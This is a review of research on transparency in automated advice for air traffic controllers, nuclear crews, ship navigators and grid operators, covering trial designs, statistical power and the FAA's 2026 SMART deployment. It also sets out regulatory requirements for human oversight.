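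Transparency had no significant main effect on any measure. The researchers had expected it to improve responses, but if anything, responses were worse with more transparency. In one Italian scenario, its effect depended on the advice. As transparency rose, participants agreed more with the group's solution and less with the personal and optimal solutions.

The effects of conformance were significant but varied between scenarios. In the other Italian scenario, controllers agreed most with the optimal solution. They changed its miss distance by an average of 0.54 miles, compared with 1.62 miles for their supposedly personal solution. In one Swedish scenario, controllers there agreed least with the optimal solution. The Swedish optimal solution had a target separation of about 10.5 miles between the aircraft and came late in the run, whereas the Italian one had a target of about 7 miles and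 came early.

The personal solutions also reflected each controller's own approach less closely than intended, because the researchers had only six examples of each conflict from each controller, and most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way every time. In the Italian scenario where the optimal solution did best, controllers rated it as closer to their own preference than the personal one, so that result does not show that people dislike advice that resembles their own solutions. An earlier project, MUFASA, tested this more directly by giving 16 controllers disguised replays of their own solutions. The controllers accepted these more often than other solutions and responded faster.

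### The controllers who wanted a different distance

Westin and colleagues then split the controllers in each country into two equal groups by how close their usual miss distance was to the one in the optimal advisory. As transparency rose, responses to that advisory generally stayed the same or improved in the closer group but tended to worsen in the other. In one Italian scenario with the full explanation, the median change to the advised distance was 0 miles in the closer group and 2.57 miles in the other.

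The most likely reason is that the text gave the software's target distance, so controllers who wanted a different distance could see the mismatch and correct it. If a controller who prefers 10 miles learns that an advisory will leave about 8, changing the turn is a sensible use of the information. A trial that measured only acceptance would count that change as a failure of the display.

Westin and colleagues therefore argue that transparency should be used to improve understanding rather than acceptance. It should raise acceptance of a good solution and lower acceptance of a poor one, but which solution is best depends partly on the controller. They propose that transparency should help the controller make an informed decision about whether the advice suits the situation, which may mean that greater understanding leads to less agreement with the advice.

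This is a good argument, but the trial does not establish that transparency improved understanding. The controllers rated their own understanding on a six-point scale of agreement with the statement "I can understand why the system suggested that solution." In Sweden, the middle half of the ratings for personal advisories ran from 5 to 6 even with the plain line, so a better display had little room to raise them. In one Italian scenario, the closer group reported understanding the fully explained advisory better than the other group, although both saw the same display. The rating may have partly measured whether controllers agreed with the advisory. Asking controllers to state the intended miss distance or to predict the agent's next solution would have been a stronger test.

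The comparison between the groups also needs some caution because seven measures, four scenarios and three levels of transparency allowed 84 possible comparisons. Eleven were significant, against about four expected by chance. The pattern is probably real, but the measures overlap, so the 11 results are not independent. The researchers also compared the groups separately at each level of transparency, so a significant difference at the highest level and a non-significant one at the lowest do not prove that the difference grew with transparency.

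### What 18 controllers can detect

A trial with 18 people can easily miss an effect that matters. When each person uses both displays, the smallest difference that a trial of n people has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly (1.96 + 0.84) ÷ √n, measured in standard deviations of the differences between each person's two scores. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

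For 18 people, the formula gives 0.66, or about 0.70 after correcting for the small sample. For 14 people, the corrected figure is about 0.81. These figures are only rough guides to MAHALO's sensitivity because it compared three levels of transparency rather than two.

Suppose controllers rate their agreement with advisories from 0 to 100, and the difference between their ratings for the two displays has a standard deviation of 20 points. A study with 18 controllers would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 14 points. If the true difference were 5 points, the chance would be about 17%, and the study would need around 128 controllers to raise it to 80%.

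A confidence interval makes the uncertainty easier to see. If the 18 controllers' average rating rose by 2 points, the 95% interval would run from about −8 to 12, so the new display might have noticeably lowered or raised agreement. To show that two displays are practically equivalent, researchers have to decide beforehand on the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then collect enough data for the whole interval to fall within that limit.

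Few research teams can recruit 128 controllers, but they can ask each participant to make many more decisions. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* describes an experiment in which 24 people each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would come too close, some alone and some with software that was right 90% of the time. With this many decisions, researchers can measure each person's behaviour precisely, but the 24 people are no more representative of all controllers. Also, nobody could make 2,400 realistic decisions about advisories in a day's simulation.

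### When the explained advice is wrong

The MAHALO trial used advisories that differed in style, but it did not include a set of unsafe ones for controllers to catch. The TAPAS malfunction tests included failures but did not compare displays. The clearest experiments on wrong advice mostly involve people who are not controllers.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment with 131 students, who chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended a vehicle and was wrong 25% of the time. In half the missions, participants saw only the weight the software gave each factor, such as fuel use. In the other half, they also saw its calculations and which vehicle it rated better on each factor. A careful participant could spot an error, for example when the calculation left out rain that appeared on the map.

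With the fuller display, participants accepted significantly more of the correct advice but rejected no more of the wrong advice. They also decided faster, reported a lower workload, trusted the software more and found it easier to use. Without separate figures for wrong advice, the display would have appeared to improve every measure.

In some of the experiment's missions, the software made a mistake that did not change which vehicle was best, so participants could not rely on rejecting the advice whenever they noticed an error. A control room trial could similarly include a slightly wrong climb rate that leaves the advised turn safe.

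The researchers also tested a label that showed whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the label read "somewhat", participants rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, so the labels brought no overall benefit.

A display can also make people more willing to accept advice without helping them judge it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people assessed used-car prices with software that combined photographs and written specifications. Some participants saw the separate assessment from each source. The researchers set the combined advice to be right 75% of the time, whether or not the two sources agreed.

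When participants could see that the sources agreed, they accepted more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Written explanations also increased acceptance, which improved accuracy because most of the advice was right. In a control room, a message that both the radar track and the flight plan support an advisory could likewise make operators more likely to accept it, whether or not it is right. Advice is often more reliable when sources agree, so it was reasonable for participants to trust it more. That trust is misplaced when both sources share an error or when, as in this study, agreement is unrelated to whether the advice is right.

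Trust questionnaires do not show whether a display improves understanding. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports two experiments in which people steered a simulated ship with an aid that was wrong in four of 32 manoeuvres. People's trust in the aid correlated only weakly with how often they followed it.

### A display that helped with the first failure

An air traffic experiment had a more encouraging result. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, combines results from 48 people with air traffic control experience. They worked several blocks of traffic with software that resolved every conflict correctly, until it gave an instruction that would put one aircraft in conflict with another. Half the participants had a side view of the traffic.

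In *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control*, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) report that conflict resolution software and a side-view display both helped novices and professionals under different traffic loads. Participants were less successful when the software first failed, but the drop was much smaller for those with the side view. Those participants also answered more SAGAT questions correctly, such as one about an aircraft's relative altitude.

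The students in the vehicle experiment may have missed more errors because their display mainly showed the software's calculations, which they had to compare with the map. The side view showed the traffic, including the aircraft that the bad instruction would endanger. This supports displays that let controllers check the advice directly. But the experiments also differed in the participants' experience, the task and the frequency of errors, so comparing them cannot show which kind of display is better.

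Wickens measured the first failure because it is the one people least expect. After seeing one bad advisory, participants watch for another, so each person provides only one such observation. With 24 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% success to about 86%, but would often miss smaller improvements. A trial could measure the first failure and then continue with a mix of good and bad advice, as long as researchers analyse the two parts separately.

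The errors also have to vary. In one advisory, the software might overlook a third aircraft that is visible on the radar screen. In another, the advice and the display might both use the same wrong speed, so controllers could not detect the error from the screen. A display that helps with the first error may make the second more convincing. Researchers should establish the correct answers before the trial by running simulations and consulting controllers who are not taking part.

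For a flow manager, a whole day's plan might count as one piece of advice. The researchers could plant a few faults in it, such as a delay that moves a hotspot into the next hour, then ask the manager which measures they would remove and what would happen without them. That would test understanding better than asking the manager whether to accept the plan.

### Training, order and workload

An unfamiliar display starts at a disadvantage, which may have affected the ARTIMATION trial. Participants should therefore practise until they can read both displays accurately, for instance until they give the correct miss distance in nine cases out of ten. A fixed training time is easier to schedule, but some participants will still be learning when data collection begins. Training should also show participants that the software can be wrong, unless the trial is about how they respond to its first failure.

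The order in which participants use the displays can also affect the result. People improve with practice and become tired, so half the participants should start with each display. MAHALO used a Latin square, which varies the order so that no condition always comes early or late. This balances the effects of practice between conditions, but the controllers still saw each of the same two conflicts nine times. By the later runs, they may have known the traffic well enough to need no explanation.

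Understanding can also carry over from one display to another. A controller who learns from the richer display that the software avoids stopping climbs may remember this when using the plain one, which would make the difference between the displays look smaller. Testing each display on a separate group avoids this problem but requires many more people. To detect a difference of 0.70 standard deviations between two groups, a trial would need about 33 people in each.

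Finally, participants need enough other work that they have to divide their attention. MAHALO's agent managed the routine traffic, the controllers had no radio calls to make, and the simulation paused while they gave their ratings. Those conditions make it easier to study opinions of an advisory, but they remove much of the work that reading one could interrupt. A more realistic run would include radio calls, handovers between sectors, several conflicts at once and long quiet periods. Researchers could then count missed calls and late instructions to other aircraft to see what controllers neglected in order to read the explanation.

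## Evidence from power grid, nuclear and ship control

If richer displays help nuclear, ship and grid operators more than they have helped air traffic controllers, differences in the work may explain why. Controllers have minutes to keep aircraft apart and can see most of the traffic on one screen. Nuclear crews run a plant whose parts all affect one another, ship crews steer vessels that respond slowly, and grid operators prepare hours ahead for failures that may never happen.

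### What 17 studies agree on

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 papers, selected from 1,575, with experiments that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. Nine were military studies, mostly involving drones or ground troops. Two came from civil aviation and one from nuclear power.

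Nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness. Some found that it improved with transparency and others found no effect, but none found that it fell. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. In a study of helicopters working with drones, scores improved on SAGAT, which tests people's knowledge of the situation, but not on SART, in which people rate their own awareness. Workload rose in only two studies.

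The results are more consistent in the six studies where people had to judge proposals, which is the situation closest to a controller's advisory. In three of them, people with more transparent displays were better at accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones, and no study found that they were worse. By contrast, in the experiment where 131 students chose between unmanned vehicles, the fuller display did not help them reject wrong advice. With more transparent displays, responses were faster in two studies, slower in another and no different in a fourth. Only one of the six studies measured awareness, so the better decisions may not have come from a better grasp of the situation as a whole.

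Few of the participants worked in the job that the experiment simulated. Twelve studies used people without relevant expertise, usually students or local residents. Van de Merwe and colleagues count four studies with experts, but two of those tested car drivers, which leaves one with nuclear operators and one with airline pilots. All 17 studies compared displays with progressively more information, so if the fullest display did best, the cause could be the last item added or the combination.

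Eight of the studies based their displays on the three-level transparency model by Chen and colleagues. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) found that designers had interpreted its levels differently, sometimes within a single display. "Level 3" results from different laboratories may therefore concern different information. Skraaning and colleagues also judged the model's effects on awareness to be weak or absent, and concluded that nobody had yet validated it.

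### Nuclear plants: components and agents

Much of the automation in a nuclear plant consists of small functions spread throughout the plant. A controller keeps a tank at a set level, an interlock stops a pump from starting while a valve is closed, and a protection system shuts equipment down when a reading passes its limit. Any of these can change the state of the plant without operator input, so an operator may have trouble telling an automatic action from a fault.

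Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested licensed crews in a simulator that models a whole plant. In two experiments, crews operated the plant and dealt with disturbances while small automatic functions were also running. The transparent version of the interface marked automatic activity next to the components on the plant displays, added dedicated displays for following controllers and programs in detail, and announced what the automation was doing. According to the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, making these functions transparent led crews to respond faster to disturbances, detect more deviations, achieve more of their goals and find the work less complex.

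The evidence on awareness is weaker because both experiments relied on SART self-ratings. Self-rated awareness did not change when feedback only identified the failed equipment, but it improved when spoken messages also gave the cause. This slightly favours giving explanations, although SART mostly measures confidence. The faster responses and additional detections are better evidence that the crews knew what was going on.

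In a further experiment, a software agent carried out the procedures for starting a cold reactor, while the crew watched and stepped in when the agent was interrupted. In one condition, the crew had to work out the state of the plant from its temperatures, pressures and other readings. In the other, they also had separate displays of the agent's current step, alerts, remaining actions and past actions.

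Crews with these extra displays scored no better than crews without them on a test of how well they had followed changes in the plant. They also achieved no more of their goals and reported the same workload, but they detected fewer deviations and checked less of the system's information.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews could not watch both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. This is plausible, because an operator can check the automation and the valve together when a mark appears beside the valve, but has to read a list of the agent's actions separately. However, the component experiments also used some dedicated displays, so separation cannot be the whole reason. The crews' role had also changed from operating the plant to supervising it.

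The result also does not show that explaining an agent's reasoning is useless, because the displays mainly covered what the agent was doing and would do next, and an agent that follows a written procedure has few choices to explain. A more informative test would compare showing the same step beside the pump it affects with showing it on a separate screen. The controllers in the TAPAS trial found it very useful when the designers moved the conflict tables onto the radar screen, which suggests that location also matters outside nuclear plants.

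Hiding an automated component from operators can be much worse than showing them too much about it. Skraaning and colleagues describe the Boeing 737 MAX, whose larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software that pushed the nose down whenever a sensor indicated too steep a climb. The company assumed the software would work reliably in the background and left it out of the crew's manual and training for the new model. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots fought an automatic system they could not understand.

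Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that operators should see everything. Electronic stability control in cars corrects a skid silently, and drivers would gain little from seeing its calculations. What a person needs to see seems to depend on what they must do when the function fails. The pilots had to recognise the false correction and counter it by hand, so they needed to know that the software existed and when it was acting.

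### Ships: better understanding, more slowly

Software that steers a ship clear of others must decide, within collision regulations, whether to hold course or manoeuvre. Pharmer and colleagues explain that when two ships cross, the one approaching from the other's left should give way and pass behind, while the other keeps its course and speed. A navigator supervising the software therefore needs to know which ships it has detected and which one it calculates must give way. The supervisor may not be on board. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, Van de Merwe describes operators who would monitor ships from a remote-control position and take over when necessary.

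*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's dissertation, describes how such a display was developed. Interviews with and observations of 11 navigators established what people need to know to avoid a collision. Five navigators then helped to refine the designs in workshops. Involving navigators from the start avoids the late consultation that Fennedy and colleagues criticised in air traffic.

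In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the software's output in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The four versions of the display differed in how much of the software's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data they showed.

Navigators' awareness improved with more transparent displays, and their workload did not rise. Complex traffic generally lowered awareness, but with the more transparent displays it did not lower comprehension, so navigators could still follow the software's reasoning. By contrast, ARTIMATION's experts felt that they understood solutions to hard conflicts no better with a heat map or a storyboard than with the solution alone.

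Despite this improvement, navigators took longer to understand the software's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning, and the researchers advise care in time-critical work. A navigator with 15 minutes before a close pass has time for some extra reading, but the Madrid controller, with four minutes and other aircraft to handle, may not.

Two features of the experiment probably made the displays seem more effective than they would be in service. The navigators only had to interpret the information, without steering a ship or doing other duties. The comprehension score also covered the software's reasoning, which the less transparent versions left out, so part of the gain may reflect only that some navigators could read the answer on the display. Even so, the experiment is among the best evidence that people who know the job can use reasoning shown on a display.

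Explaining the software beforehand may avoid the delay. In their simplified ship task, Pharmer and colleagues found that people followed a decision aid more often, and performed better, when the instructions told them which factors it considered. Showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation did not help. This supports leaving the stable facts about a system to training. But the aid was usually right, so following it more often would raise performance even if people became no better at spotting its errors.

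### Overloaded power lines

A transmission line overheats if it carries too much power. Grid operators cannot move power to another line the way a flow manager reroutes a flight, because electricity divides among the available paths according to their electrical properties. If protective equipment disconnects an overloaded line, its power shifts to the remaining lines and may overload them too. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that such a chain of failures can cause a large-scale blackout.

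Operators also have to plan for overloads that a failure could cause. Suppose two parallel lines bring wind power to a city. Each can carry 1,000 megawatts, and they are carrying 700 and 500. If either line failed, the other would have to carry 1,200. Operators normally keep the grid in a state where it can survive the loss of any single line, a rule known as N-1. A map of present flows would not show the possible overload, so a useful display has to show the flows after each possible failure.

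One remedy is to pay a wind farm to produce 200 megawatts less and a power station near the city to produce 200 more. This is expensive when it happens often. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) puts the cost of managing congestion in Germany at €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024.

Switching inside substations is cheaper because no power station has to change its output. The lines at a substation meet at busbars, which are large metal conductors. If an operator moves some of the lines to a second busbar, power takes a different route, perhaps through a third line with spare capacity. This may cause another overload, much as delaying flights can move a hotspot to another sector.

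A substation with ten connections, each of which can go to either of two busbars, has 512 different arrangements. Eight such substations together have 512⁸, or about 5 billion trillion. Many would be unusable, but nobody could search through the rest by hand. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (Bastianel, Ergun and Roald, 2026) proposes choosing a small set of good arrangements in advance for different combinations of wind and demand. Operators could learn a small set, but if software produced an unfamiliar arrangement every day, they would need a new explanation each time.

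### GridOptions: several plans instead of one

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses a tool called GridOptions in its control room to find switching plans up to a day ahead. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the tool covered only eight substations and that even simple switching strategies could reduce line congestion by 10% to 20%.

The tool looks for plans that score well on several objectives, including the security of the grid and the simplicity of the plan, and that also differ from one another. In this kind of search, software sorts candidate plans into categories, for instance by the number of switching actions, and keeps the best in each category instead of only the best overall. For the two lines above, with invented details, an operator might see this:

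| Plan | Switching actions | Load on the other line if the busier one fails | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 120% | Nothing to carry out | Relies on paying generators |
| A | 1 | 98% | Quick to apply and reverse | Little margin if the wind rises |
| B | 4 | 86% | Large margin | More steps that could go wrong |
| C | 2 | 93% | Leaves the busiest substation alone | Needs a busbar due for maintenance |

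Leyli-abadi and colleagues connect this design to "evaluative AI", in which software gives evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. An operator who knows that the maintenance has been cancelled can choose plan C, and one who distrusts the wind forecast can accept the extra work of plan B. Neither needs to know how the search works to make that choice. TAPAS controllers preferred to see one solution by default, but they had minutes to decide, while a grid operator planning for the next day has time to compare four plans.

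Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect such comparisons to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, but this has not yet been shown. All the plans in the table depend on the same wind forecast, so an error in it would affect every plan, and the variety of plans could make the advice look more thoroughly checked than it was. The tool they described in 2025 did not quantify this uncertainty or let operators enter their own plan and compare it with the software's. That comparison would be a good way to expose a wrong assumption on either side.

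Their paper comes from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. It analyses the design of GridOptions but does not test operators. Users have rated the tool's user experience highly, but, as with the air traffic displays, such ratings cannot show whether people notice a bad plan. Researchers could test this by planting a plan that does not account for a line already out of service, then comparing operators who see only that plan with operators who see it among three others.

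GridOptions is also a separate tool with a simple interface. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a study from Delft, describes operators who already gather information from several fragmented systems. NESO, the operator of Britain's electricity system, found that the minimal interfaces of existing tools for switching plans make them less effective in control rooms. Given the results of the nuclear start-up experiment, adding another screen looks risky. Marking the proposed switches on the grid diagram that operators already watch might work better.

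The French grid operator RTE is trying language models for studies carried out further from real time. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes agents that turn a request into a series of steps, show the plan to an expert for approval, run the simulations and summarise the results. In early tests, the system completed an N-1 analysis on realistic grids. The software filters out power lines that stay within their limits so that the results fit within the amount of text the model can handle, though the expert can call up the details. This leaves less to read, but the summary could omit a line at 99% of its limit. Trials with RTE's staff are planned.

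### Displays that experts hardly notice

*Visualization Was Here* (Parsons, 2025) studied NASA flight controllers, who look after the International Space Station from the ground. Parsons had expected to redesign their displays, but found controllers working with simple tables, line graphs, coloured status indicators and text logs, spread over four to six monitors each, and rarely giving these displays much thought. He came to nearly the opposite view from almost all the other work in this area, which assumes that a better display will draw people's attention to something useful.

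In interviews, the controllers said that much of the time they monitored these screens passively, until a change of colour or a crossed threshold caught their attention. At other times they scanned the screens in a regular pattern, looking for small departures from what they expected. They also adapted the displays to their own habits, and some marked risk zones on the screen with masking tape or sticky notes. When something looked wrong, they talked to colleagues and consulted procedures and old logs. Parsons argues that a display in such a setting succeeds when it supports the work without demanding attention.

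This is a useful check on short trials, in which every new display is at its most noticeable. It is consistent with the ARTIMATION experts' preference for the bare solution, which looked familiar. It also gives designers a reason to leave familiar items in place, since moving one could disrupt a scanning routine that took years to form.

But Parsons relied on interviews and did not measure how quickly controllers detected faults. People can stop noticing a display that has become misleading as easily as one that works well. Regular scanning also depends on knowing what normal looks like, which changes when automation finds new solutions every day. A sensible compromise would be a display that stays unobtrusive while the automation behaves as usual and highlights unusual actions, such as a switching plan the operators have never seen.

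### Where the gains appear

The experiments that tested working operators or navigators differ in at least two ways that could account for their results, the people's task and what the fuller display added:

| Experiment | People's task | What the fuller display added | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skraaning and Jamieson, components | Operate the plant | Automatic activity, mostly tied to particular equipment | Faster responses, more deviations detected |
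| Skraaning and Jamieson, start-up agent | Supervise the agent | The agent's steps, on separate displays | Fewer deviations detected |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues, ships | Interpret the software's output | Reasoning and input data | Better awareness, slower comprehension |

Both kinds of nuclear experiment used licensed crews, so expertise cannot explain the contrast between them. Crews operating the plant could act at once when told that a valve had closed by itself, while crews watching the start-up agent could do less with a list of its steps. The air traffic trial with a side view fits this pattern, because the view gave controllers information about the traffic that they could use to check an instruction. In the ship experiment, much of the software's reasoning presumably concerned nearby ships, so it too was partly information about the traffic.

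However, airline pilots in the review, who had to check diversions that a planning tool recommended, checked less when the tool was more transparent. Perhaps the display had already given them the information they needed. It may equally have made the recommendations seem trustworthy enough not to check. Only a trial that included some bad recommendations could show which explanation is right.

Most of the evidence on accepting and rejecting proposals comes from people outside the profession. *Novices as models of expert operators* summarises experiments for nuclear control rooms in which students worked on simplified tasks. The tasks were designed to be as demanding for students as the real ones are for operators, and the two groups did experience comparable demands. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. Students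 may therefore be adequate for testing whether a display overloads people, but they are less suitable for testing whether an explanation helps, because experts and students used advice differently in the ARTIMATION trial.

Control system logs offer another way to study experienced operators. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, handle alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The researchers took measures from the simulator's logs, such as reaction time and the number of plant diagrams opened, and found that some of them helped predict whether a participant would handle the alarm successfully. A real control room could collect the same data without interrupting anyone. The logs would show that an operator had opened five diagrams when one was enough, but not whether the operator was lost or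 being thorough.

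## Putting a display into service

A display in service has to work for years, on night shifts and beside older screens, for people who never volunteered to use it. A simulator trial lasts a few days, and the participants know that someone is studying them. The most prominent current case of a tool entering service is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to predict congestion and recommend changes to routes and schedules. It went from contract to nationwide use in less than five months.

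### SMART's first months

In April 2026, three companies were still competing to build SMART, according to the trade publication The Air Current. On 22 June, the FAA chose one of them, Air Space Intelligence. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract, describes SMART as an enhancement to a larger system that will supply traffic data to the agency's national command centre. The reported price of $875 million over 12 years covers the broader contract, not SMART alone.

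The company's chief executive called the technology commercially proven because major airlines already use it, which may help explain the speed. But an airline looks after its own flights, while an FAA traffic manager has to balance everyone's, so success at airlines is only partial evidence that the technology will work for the FAA.

The FAA began limited use of SMART around Washington's three main airports on 21 September. On 10 November, it extended the tool to the airspace of all 22 en route centres. By then, according to FAA results reported by Ryan (2026) in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help, saving an average of 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel each.

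That is three or four flights a day. The published figures do not include how many recommendations managers rejected, how the FAA estimated the time each flight would have taken on its old route, or whether the reroutes delayed other flights. They measure efficiency, which can improve even if managers do not understand the advice. By early December, neither the FAA nor Air Space Intelligence seems to have published a human-factors evaluation, such as a comparison of managers' decisions with and without the tool.

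Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in old equipment, though they were still investigating the underlying cause. As Ryan reported in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said SMART could not have contributed, because it has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that run controllers' radar screens. This separation prevents a fault in SMART from corrupting the radar picture, but a fault could still lead managers to send too many flights into a sector.

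### What traffic managers see

The FAA says its staff often have to consult many screens and spreadsheets for information such as the weather and airport capacity. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. According to the agency's description, quoted in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026), the display shows the paths of aircraft, the capacity of the airspace, and where weather or heavy traffic may disrupt flights. A government photograph in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) shows a giant screen with a dense map of blue and pink flight paths. A map like that can show where traffic converges, but a manager would need a chart or timeline to see how far a sector exceeds its capacity.

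None of these descriptions covers the reasons, if any, that accompany a recommendation. FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes them to the facilities concerned, where managers decide whether to act. This route makes the omission more important, because even a good explanation on the specialists' screen could get lost in the two handovers between them and the managers.

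A short note attached to the recommendation would help. An invented example might read: "Move eight flights to the northern route between 16:00 and 17:00. Otherwise 52 will enter a sector that can take 44. This forecast was made at 13:10 and assumes the storm arrives by 15:30. Check again at 15:00." The local manager could compare the storm assumption with the latest weather without knowing how the software works.

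Putting everything in one place should reduce searching, but only if people stop using the old screens. If a manager keeps a spreadsheet open after the change, the designers should find out what it contains before removing it. Like the stack of paper flight strips, it may provide a cue that nobody has recognised as information.

### Who may say no

Published accounts differ on who decides whether to accept a recommendation. Pope and Ryan say local managers do. Klawans cites a New York Times report that controllers can heed or ignore the recommendations, and Duffy also described them as going to controllers. "Controller" may just be a loose term for FAA staff, but the difference is important in a busy sector, where a manager might accept a reroute that the controller thinks will create a difficult crossing. Members of Congress asked the FAA whether staff could override a recommendation after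 local management had accepted it, and how that would be recorded.

In all the accounts, controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. A controller may therefore have to handle traffic that a recommendation has made more complex, without seeing the recommendation or the reason for it. A workable rule would name who can accept, change or cancel a measure, set a deadline for each, and require whoever accepts it to tell the sectors that will receive the extra flights.

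### A trial period beside current tools

A careful launch usually begins with a shadow trial, in which the software makes recommendations from live traffic but nobody acts on them. Staff work with their existing tools, and the team later compares their decisions with the recommendations. This reveals bad data and impossible advice at little risk. However, the trial cannot show what would have happened if staff had followed the advice, and people may read the advice less carefully when nothing depends on it. A period of limited use should follow, and the team should set the conditions for expanding or stopping it before it begins.

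The FAA's plan resembled this. *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details* describes a demonstration in high-level en route airspace that would expand as the FAA validated the process, and *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* puts the floor of that airspace at 24,000 feet. Lawmakers understood that the FAA would evaluate the tool around Washington for 90 days before using it nationwide, but the FAA expanded it nationwide on day 50. The FAA may have had good reasons for moving early, but it has not published the standard the tool had to meet.

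Fifty days is also a short time to find rare problems. Even if none of the 180 reroutes had gone wrong, the true rate of bad reroutes could still have been as high as about 1 in 60, at 95% confidence. That limit assumes the flights were independent, but several may have come from the same recommendation. The period also missed the summer thunderstorm season and winter snow, when the advice would be hardest to get right.

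In October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause use of a new AI air traffic control tool. According to *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026), they said they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports and knew of no effort to train staff to use it. A week before the letter, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported that a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of the worries of Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman. Beyer was still among the lawmakers who supported the letter, which suggests that a private assurance did not replace the need for test reports.

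Airlines had a different complaint. Their trade association praised the project in June, but days before the launch the airlines still did not know whether they could opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), which relays a report by Politico. Their cooperation matters because airlines and the FAA often plan from different data and to different timetables, so conflicts between their plans may emerge only when a flight is at the gate or in the air, as the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* explains. Other critics say that SMART will not solve air traffic control's bigger problems, according to Rose's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). They may be right, but their objection is about priorities and has little bearing on whether the display works.

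### Training before the first shift

The lawmakers also said several sources had told them that frontline staff heard about SMART only days before the launch, or not at all. If so, staff had little or no time to learn when the tool tends to be wrong. It is unclear how widespread this was, because neither Pope's nor Ryan's report on the expansion quotes a working controller or the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA had consulted the union. The November announcement did not address their questions about testing and training.

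Training needs to cover how the software behaves as well as how to operate it. In the trials of conflict displays, controllers mostly wanted the software's general preferences explained beforehand, so they would not have to read them during a shift. For a flow tool, an instructor could replay a day when the forecast was badly wrong and ask trainees at what point they would have noticed. Trainees should also practise handing over partway through a measure. The incoming manager needs to know which measures are active, what each assumes and when to recheck it, because the software's reasons may no longer be on screen.

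### What regulators ask for

Under EASA's guidance on operational explainability, developers decide whether each output that matters to the user's task needs an explanation. Any explanation has to be clear and help the user judge whether the output is appropriate. Its level of detail should suit the task, the situation and the user's expertise, its timing should suit the urgency, and the user should be able to ask for more detail. Under the guidance, developers should also show that the explanations are valid, indicate how reliable an output is, and warn users when the system is operating outside the conditions it was designed for.

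The guidance has developers start from the need for an explanation, which fits the evidence from controllers fairly well, since a routine turn may need none. The request for an indication of reliability has less support, because confidence labels in one experiment made students reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. The guidance also sets no minimum score for users on a test of understanding, so a developer could meet the objectives with a display that is easy to read but doesn't help anyone.

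EASA's guidance does not apply to the FAA. In the United States, White House budget office memorandum M-25-21 lists AI in traffic control systems among its "high-impact" uses. For these uses, it requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and operator training. The lawmakers asked whether the government had classified SMART as high-impact.

The European Union's AI Act has its own rules on human oversight for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Organisations that use such systems must give the job to people with the training and authority to do it. But these duties reach fewer control rooms than one might expect:

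| Control room | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Electricity, gas, heating and water supply | High-risk if the AI is a "safety component" |
| Road traffic | High-risk if the AI is a "safety component" |
| Air traffic | Not on the list of high-risk uses; left to aviation law |
| Railways and ships | Mostly left to EU rail and marine equipment law |

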